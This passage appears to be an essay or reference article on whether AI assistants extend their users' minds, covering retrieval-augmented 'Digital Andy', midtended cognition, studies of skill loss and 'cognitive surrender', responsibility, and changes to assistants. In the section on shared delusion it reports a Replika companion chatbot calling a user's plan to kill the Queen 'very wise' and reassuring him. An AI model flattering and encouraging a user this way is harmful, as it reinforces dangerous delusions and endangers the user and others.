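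*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". That seems right for new answers the model generates, but too broad for assistants in general, because a saved note that an assistant returns word for word needs no more checking than one in a notebook.

### Dropping a condition or adding one

Margondai and colleagues prefer to think of such systems as *AI extenders*, a term from Hernández-Orallo and Vold's *AI Extenders* (2019). Vold and Hernández-Orallo define these in *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health* as tightly coupled cognitive extenders that use machine learning and other AI tools. According to Margondai and colleagues, an AI extender does not require its user to endorse its answers automatically, so the user can check them and still be extended by it.

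This avoids the dilemma but weakens the argument that the assistant is part of Otto's mind, because the trust condition was part of the case for saying that his notebook functions as a belief. Without that condition, one can still say that the assistant extends what Otto can do. But a telescope also extends what an astronomer can see, and that is compatible with the embedded view. Hernández-Orallo and Vold start from the stronger claim that tools can become as essential to cognition as the brain. But something can be essential to thinking without being part of it, as the heart is.

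Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, instead adds a condition, *maintainability*, because an AI system, unlike a notebook, can change after the user has come to rely on it and can also change what the user wants. Maintainability requires the person to keep evaluating whether the system is still reliable, trustworthy and accessible, and to be able to disconnect it if it isn't. The system must also have an off switch from the start. Oliveira regards this as partly spelling out what Clark and Chalmers took for granted, since it would make no sense to test a resource once and then trust it forever.

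Constant evaluation can be compatible with automatic endorsement if Otto reviews the assistant from time to time and accepts individual answers without review, much as people trust a watch that they occasionally set. A harder problem is that the assistant may influence the judgment Otto uses to evaluate it. Oliveira cites research in which music recommendations shifted people's preferences. A listener whose taste has shifted may find the recommendations better than before.

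Maintainability also fails the parity test. Inga can't disconnect her memory when it becomes unreliable, but it is still part of her mind. The condition is better understood as advice about what to let into one's mind than as a test of what is already there. Oliveira gives this kind of advice in concluding that people should hold off on coupling with AI until they understand it better.

### If the assistant thinks, whose thinking is it?

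Adams and Aizawa would say that none of these conditions settles the question, because the answer depends on what kind of process goes on inside the tool. Language models weaken their case against tools, because Adams and Aizawa can no longer cite language processing as something devices can't do. They could still appeal to how the processing works, since a language model need not follow the laws of human memory and perception.

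Their other mark of the cognitive, non-derived content, is also disputed. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) consider several theories of what makes an inner state represent something. Roughly, these require that the state carry information about the thing, be caused by it in the right way, share its structure, or have the function of tracking it. They argue that language models satisfy key conditions of each theory, citing research into the models' internal workings. None of these conditions depends on convention, so if they are right, the assistant has non-derived content, which the notebook's ink lacked. They don't conclude that models have minds, because they find the evidence inconclusive on whether models are disposed to act as beliefs and desires require.

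Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, take the opposite view of content. They compare a language model to an AI system that decides where to put a city's road signs. A stop sign has a purpose only because people gave it one, and they think the same is true of the system that places the signs. It is new, however, for something with borrowed meaning to produce more of it. But models' dependence on human writing doesn't show that their content is borrowed. People also learn most of their concepts from others, and Adams and Aizawa themselves argued that a thought can depend on someone else's invention without having conventional content.

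If real cognition goes on in the assistant, that removes one objection to the extended mind but raises another, because the cognition might be the assistant's own. This problem didn't arise for Otto's notebook, which has no mind. When a friend works out Otto's route for him, the friend's planning is cognitive, but nobody would normally call it Otto's. Adams and Aizawa's marks were meant to distinguish thinking from other processes, not one thinker's thoughts from another's. Coupling doesn't show whose thoughts they are either, since two people in conversation constantly influence each other and still have separate minds.

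### Who starts the search?

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, ask whether a language model can itself have an extended mind. Their test case is Digital Andy, which answers questions in the style of Andy Clark. To build it, they divided 58 of his publications, nearly 980,000 words, into short passages. Software converted each passage into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings got similar lists. When someone asks a question, an application converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar lists and sends them to the model (OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in the tests) along with the question. The model's internal settings don't change, so it relies on the passages somewhat as Otto relies on his notebook.

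The comparison faces what Smart and colleagues call the *redundancy problem*. Without the passages, and with only a standard instruction to be helpful, the model answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the Germanic origins of the name. When they told it to impersonate Clark, it identified Otto correctly, still without the passages. It had evidently learned some of Clark's work in training, whereas Otto does not also remember the address written in his notebook.

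Smart and colleagues don't think a second copy matters. If Inga also kept a notebook and read the address from it, the entry would guide her just as it guides Otto, even though she could have remembered it. Likewise, someone who can multiply 777 by 999 mentally may still do it on paper. But the model must actually use the passages, and there are signs that it does. It connected a puzzle called the Dark Room Problem with Clark's work on the brain as a predictor only when it had the passages. The test was small, with 20 questions, one response to each in every condition, and an informal judgment of quality. It shows that the passages made some difference, but not how much any given answer depended on them.

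Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system because of the *agency problem*. Otto opens his own notebook because he wants to get to the museum, but Digital Andy's model never looks anything up. The application receives the question, finds the passages, calls the model and delivers the reply. The model could just as well be called part of the application's extended system as the application part of the model's. They also imagine a helper named George who looks things up for Otto. They think Otto might still count as having the belief if George acts at his request or anticipates what he needs, but the application does not serve the model in this way. According to a footnote, they do not all agree about how important the agency problem is, and the view is that of the lead author, Smart, so the conclusion can't simply be ascribed to Clark.

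It also applies only to one design. In *active* retrieval, the model drafts an answer and starts a search if the probabilities it assigned to its own words suggest that the answer will be poor. This deals with both problems, because the model searches only when its internal memory falls short, and it starts the search itself. Smart and colleagues point out that ChatGPT can already search the web without being explicitly told to.

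That progress only partly helps the case for counting the assistant as part of Otto's mind. Otto starts the process when he asks for his note, and he sets the goal when he asks for a booking, but the agent then decides which websites to consult and which days to compare. By the standard that Digital Andy failed, the museum's website is now a better candidate for part of the agent's extended system than for part of Otto's. The agent even consults Otto when it asks whether he prefers mornings. As an assistant initiates more of the work, it becomes more like George and less like a notebook.

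### Midtended cognition

In all these cases, Otto asks for something and gets back a finished result. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo are more interested in help that arrives while a person is still forming an intention. For example, a speaker at a conference starts to say that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but his writing is too... and can't find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker takes it because it was the word they wanted. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo use the term *midtended cognition*, a cross between "intended" and "extended", for cases where a machine supplies part of an intention as it forms. They define it as cases where a generative system's contributions become constitutive of how a person intentionally produces something, while the person keeps some sense of agency or authorship over it.

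Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think the trust-and-glue conditions miss such cases because they assume that only the person generates anything. With an ordinary tool, the less we notice it, the more directly it seems to serve our intentions. But a tennis player using a smart racket that adjusts their movements may feel completely absorbed in the game while the racket anticipates and alters each stroke. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo compare generative AI to clay that begins to shape itself by anticipating the potter's hands.

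Midtended cognition differs from ordinary chatbot use in the size of the pieces that the person and the system exchange. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call an exchange of complete texts or images conversation, and they place many current uses of generative AI in that category. In midtended cognition the pieces are smaller, such as single words. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo see programmers' use of code completion as a partial example. By this measure, Otto's three uses are all conversation. He would come closer to midtended cognition if he were writing to a friend about the exhibition and the assistant kept completing his sentences, especially if it had adapted to his earlier letters.

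Calling the machine's contributions "constitutive" assumes what critics of the extended mind deny. On the embedded view, the suggested word prompts the speaker's thought without being part of it, just as the colleague prompts it without becoming part of the speaker's mind. A sense of authorship is not a strong test either, since Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo say that people may adopt a suggestion out of laziness or fear that their own work would be worse. But their account identifies a kind of endorsement that the notebook never involved. Otto can check an address against a street sign, whereas someone who accepts a suggested word can only ask whether it is what they meant. If the word arrived before they had decided what to say, they have no earlier intention to check it against.

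## What does relying on AI do to a person's abilities, judgement and responsibility?

Psychologists use the term *cognitive offloading* for using an outside resource to reduce the mental work a task requires, whether or not the resource is part of the mind. Someone who offloads to an AI assistant may do better with it and worse once it is gone, so an experiment has to measure performance both with the assistant and after it is removed. A drop after removal doesn't refute the extended mind thesis, because Otto is also worse off without his notebook. It doesn't confirm the thesis either, because the embedded view predicts the same drop.

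But Otto's bad memory comes from Alzheimer's disease, not from his notebook. If he loses the notebook, he is no worse off than if he had never used it. The worry about AI is that people who lose it will do worse than if they had never used it. Testing this requires a comparison group that worked without AI from the start.

### With the AI and after it

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran such a test with nearly a thousand high school math students, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students all attended one large school in Turkey, and the trial took four 90-minute sessions in the fall of 2023. One group practiced with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model (GPT-4) but had instructions meant to protect learning.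 Practice grades rose by 48 percent with GPT Base and by 127 percent with GPT Tutor. When students later worked alone, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than students who had practiced without AI. GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss, but its advantage in practice did not carry over to working alone. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who used AI also overestimated how well they were learning.

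In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with help from GPT-5, which appeared in a sidebar and had been given the solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

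The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group. The second experiment screened people with a pretest instead, and the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71 percent of problems and the control group 77 percent. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76 percent of problems and skipped 8 percent, while the control group solved 89 percent and skipped 1 percent.

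In all three experiments, the gap in skipping was about half the gap in solving, so up to half of the loss may be unwillingness to try rather than inability. Participants had little reason to try, since their pay didn't depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over months of use.

Programmers learning a new tool also learned less with AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. This group scored an average of 4.15 points lower than the others on a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI. (Shen and Tamkin give this as 17 percent, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15.)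 The largest gap was on debugging questions, probably because people who worked alone ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, though all of them completed the second task, while 4 of the 26 people working alone did not. Some people in the AI group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

### Answers or explanations

How people used the AI seems to matter a lot. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. The gap was larger in Shen and Tamkin's study, where four developers who had the AI write all their code averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Two others also had it write their code but then asked questions until they understood it, and they averaged 86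 percent.

Two people are too few to support any conclusion, and in both studies participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested to begin with. The Turkish trial is better evidence on this point because the researchers decided who got which tutor. However, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such trials randomize the interface, not what students do in their heads.

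AI can also improve unaided skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a preregistered trial in which 968 people practiced empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. Most of the measured skills improved by about one standard deviation, a large effect. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) describes an experiment with 274 people in which math scores rose by 17 percent with ChatGPT's hints and by under 2 percent without help. *AI Cosmos* (2026) found that a system designed for learning had an advantage of about half a standard deviation over a plain assistant immediately afterwards, though its advantage over a model instructed to act as a teacher could have been due to chance. In the communication trial and the hints experiment, learners still did the part of the work they were supposed to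 be learning.

Several of these experiments used old models, but newer ones may not produce very different results. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, detected no significant difference in learning between model versions. A more capable assistant can explain better, but it can also do more of the user's work.

All this concerns people who are still learning, and there is less evidence that experts lose skills they already have. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who look for growths in the bowel. Before their clinics introduced AI assistance, they found a certain type of growth in 28.4 percent of examinations done without AI. Afterwards, they found it in 22.4 percent. But the patients before and after differed in ways that affect this rate, and doctors were not assigned at random. Some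 older technologies did not erode skills, and meta-analyses of classroom studies found that calculators improved them. Margondai and colleagues suggest that AI may differ because it can take over composing a thought, whereas a calculator takes over only the arithmetic.

### When the AI is wrong

Losing the ability to check AI matters more because AI can be wrong. In three preregistered experiments described in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants could consult an AI, and the researchers controlled whether it gave the right answer. Compared with working unaided, accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by about 15 points when it was wrong. Kyle Orland reports in the Ars Technica article *"Cognitive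 surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* that people accepted faulty reasoning 73.2 percent of the time and overruled it 19.7 percent of the time.

Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*. It closely resembles the automatic endorsement that Clark and Chalmers required of Otto. Shaw and Nave found more surrender among people who trusted AI more, enjoyed thinking less and scored lower on fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that incentives raised the share of wrong answers people rejected from 20 to 42 percent. In the same article, Shaw cautions that controlled puzzles don't fully represent how people use AI. The AI was also wrong far more often than a good assistant would be on such puzzles today, though people had no way of knowing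 when it was wrong.

Researchers knew before language models became common that adding a human to an AI does not reliably help. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, and conclude from this literature that a person and an AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. Most of those experiments used simple classifiers, and their results varied enormously, so the average is a poor guide to how people perform with a current assistant. Shaw and Nave's results show that a person working with a chatbot can fail by accepting all its answers, since the person can then do no better than the chatbot alone.

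But checking an AI's answers can also make the results worse. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A user who checks every answer, corrects 5 of the 10 errors and mistakenly overturns 9 right answers ends up with 90 + 5 − 9 = 86, fewer than if they had accepted every answer. A more skilled user who corrects 8 errors and overturns only 2 right answers ends up with 90 + 8 − 2 = 96. Checking therefore helps only if the user keeps enough skill to correct more errors than they introduce.

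The skill a user needs to improve on the AI's answers depends on how accurate the AI is. Here there are nine right answers for every wrong one, so the user raises the score only if the share of right answers they overturn is less than a ninth of the share of errors they correct. If the AI were right on 99 of 100 questions, overturning even one right answer would cancel the benefit of catching the single error. This counts all errors as equally bad. When one kind of error is much worse, it can make sense to check for it even if doing so lowers the score. As AI improves, a user needs more skill to add anything but has fewer reasons to practice. The weakness at debugging that Shen and Tamkin found is therefore worrying, because supervising an AI programmer requires finding mistakes in code.

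Clark advises thinking about a subject before turning to AI. In *AI may blunt our thinking skills* (Frankel, 2025), he recommends treating AI like a colleague who sometimes has great ideas and is sometimes "entirely off the rails".

### Delusion shared with a chatbot

Besides introducing mistakes, as it can in a puzzle, AI can help sustain a false belief that the user brings to it. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021 and told a police officer that he had come to kill the Queen. He believed he was an assassin of the Sith, the villains in *Star Wars*. For weeks he had been talking to "Sarai", a companion chatbot on the app Replika, which told him that it was impressed, called his plan "very wise" and assured him that he was well trained. Doctors later judged that he was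 suffering from psychosis, with delusions and auditory hallucinations.

The press calls such cases "AI psychosis". Osler describes them as *distributed delusions*, false beliefs that a person and an AI system sustain together. She draws on distributed cognition, a family of views that includes the extended mind thesis. In her version, the degree to which thinking is spread across people and things depends on how accessible, trusted and personalized the things are. By these measures, Chail was closely coupled with the chatbot Sarai. He had it on his phone, it answered what he had just said, and he relied on it to develop his plan.

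A journal could have stored the same plan, but Sarai was also what Osler calls a *quasi-Other*, something people experience as a companion even if they know it isn't a person. We often check what is real by asking whether someone else sees it too, and Chail's chatbot seemed to confirm his beliefs in this way. A friend might have looked alarmed or asked questions, but chatbots often agree with their users, so they give the feeling of a second opinion without the independent judgment that makes one useful.

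Osler's account explains well why closer coupling can do more harm, but it is less clear that the delusion has to extend into the chatbot. On the embedded view, the delusion was Chail's, and Sarai encouraged it, as a reckless friend might have. This view also explains why constant agreement is dangerous. The court sentenced Chail, not the company that made Sarai. Neither view shows that the chatbot caused his illness or that he would have stayed home without it, and a single court case could not show this.

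### Who is responsible?

Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* that an AI extender can change whether its user is fit to be held responsible. They use a common account of moral agency, which requires that an agent can choose freely, can work out what to do in light of moral reasons, and has the motivation and ability to act on the result.

They illustrate this with invented but technically plausible devices. Riku can't read other people's emotions, so he often doesn't notice that he has upset someone and can't consider what he owes them. A smart helmet tells him what others are feeling by analyzing their faces and voices. Once he is used to it, others can fairly blame him for ignoring someone's distress. Reko, who is already a responsible agent, starts using an assistant that plans his day, drafts his messages and tells him which tasks to drop. In time,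 his choices come from the device rather than from him, and he is no longer in full control of what he does. Jari's memory enhancer sometimes feeds him vivid images of events that never happened, and he begins to base moral decisions on them.

Telakivi and colleagues notice that it seems natural to say that Riku and his helmet together make up a moral agent, but that Reko is a moral agent whom a device is suppressing. They accept this asymmetry because they think that what makes up a cognitive system and what makes up an agent are separate questions. But if a device counts as part of the agent only when it helps, Reko's assistant could stop being part of him just because his control slipped, even if he used it in the same way. It is simpler to say that a person's capacities depend on their tools, and that responsibility depends on those capacities. This explains both cases without deciding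 where the agent ends.

Reko may also be responsible for letting the assistant take over. Telakivi and colleagues say that judging such users fairly depends on whether they chose the device and knew the risks, and that its designer can also be responsible. Skill loss complicates this, because a user who wants to stop using the device may no longer be able to manage without it. Shen and Tamkin observe that people at work remain liable for errors in what a machine produces. If an employer makes someone responsible for checking an AI's work but gives them no chance to keep up the skill this requires, that person will be blamed for errors they are unable to catch.

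If the self extended along with the mind, the responsible person might be Otto plus his notebook, as Clark and Chalmers's description of him suggests. Harris (2020), in *Why the Self Does Not Extend*, argues that this is impossible. Before Otto bought the notebook, there was one Otto. Afterwards, there is still a biological person with a poor memory who reads a notebook. If the thesis is right, there may also be a hybrid subject made up of that person and the notebook. Both continue the earlier Otto's mental life. But one person can't be identical to two later people, so theories of personal identity generally rule out survival when a life branches like this. A hybrid always contains a biological person, so its creation always causes a branch, and the hybrid can never be Otto.

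The argument may lead to an implausible conclusion. Harris admits in a footnote that if identity depends on psychological continuity, the biological person isn't the earlier Otto either, because he also has a rival for that identity. Buying a notebook would then end Otto's existence, which suggests that counting two subjects was the mistake. The same problem would arise for someone who received a brain implant, since the rest of the person would still be there as a component. Harris thinks the most defensible version of the extended mind thesis doesn't need an extended self. The case for holding Riku responsible doesn't need one either, because it requires only that the helmet really improves what he can do.

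### Changing or withdrawing an assistant

Clark and Chalmers suggested in 1998 that interfering with someone's environment might sometimes matter as much as interfering with the person. Harris cites later work by Carter and Palermos, who argue that if the self extends into a person's tools, tampering with those tools can amount to personal assault. Otto controlled his notebook, barring theft or tampering, but the company that provides an AI assistant can change it for millions of people at once.

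Osler imagines LLM-Otto, who relies on a chatbot's record of past conversations to remember his favorite places in New York. If the chatbot's company puts this record behind a paywall, the chatbot may answer with generic popular places instead. Otto would then visit those places, believing they were his favorites. In Clark and Chalmers's terms, the company would have changed his beliefs without his knowledge. Frankel describes a University of Waterloo experiment that shows how hard such changes can be to notice. Volunteers typed out a list of words to memorize, and the researchers secretly added another word to it. The volunteers were later highly confident that the extra word had been there all along.

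Users at least notice when an assistant is taken away. In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) report that OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users, many of whom protested. They object that institutions treated these users' accounts of their loss as symptoms of dependence rather than as testimony about something that mattered to them. They don't dispute that attachment to chatbots can do harm, but they argue that nobody had shown that these particular users were confused.

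The extended mind thesis supports a complaint about LLM-Otto's record better than one about GPT-4o, because a saved note can meet the trust-and-glue conditions, whereas a model's manner of conversation is not a belief that the user stored in it. People can still have good reason to mourn a companion or a way of working, but that loss is more like losing a colleague than losing a memory. Not every change can count as an assault, either. A company would be right to stop Sarai from praising an assassination plot, even though this would interfere with Chail's closely coupled tool.

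Someone who rejects the extended mind thesis can still object to most of the same conduct. Telakivi and colleagues cite Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, who point out that the main questions about responsibility, autonomy, privacy and manipulation stay the same whether an AI extender is part of the mind or only influences it. On the embedded view, a company that secretly rewrites Otto's notes still deceives him and damages something he needs to live his life. That is enough to justify advance notice of changes, a way to take one's notes elsewhere and a ban on silent edits. The two views differ more over how serious the wrong is. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink expect defenders of the extended mind to say that the embedded view overlooks a threat to the person's dignity. They expect defenders of the embedded view to reply that this treats damage to an artifact as an attack on a person.
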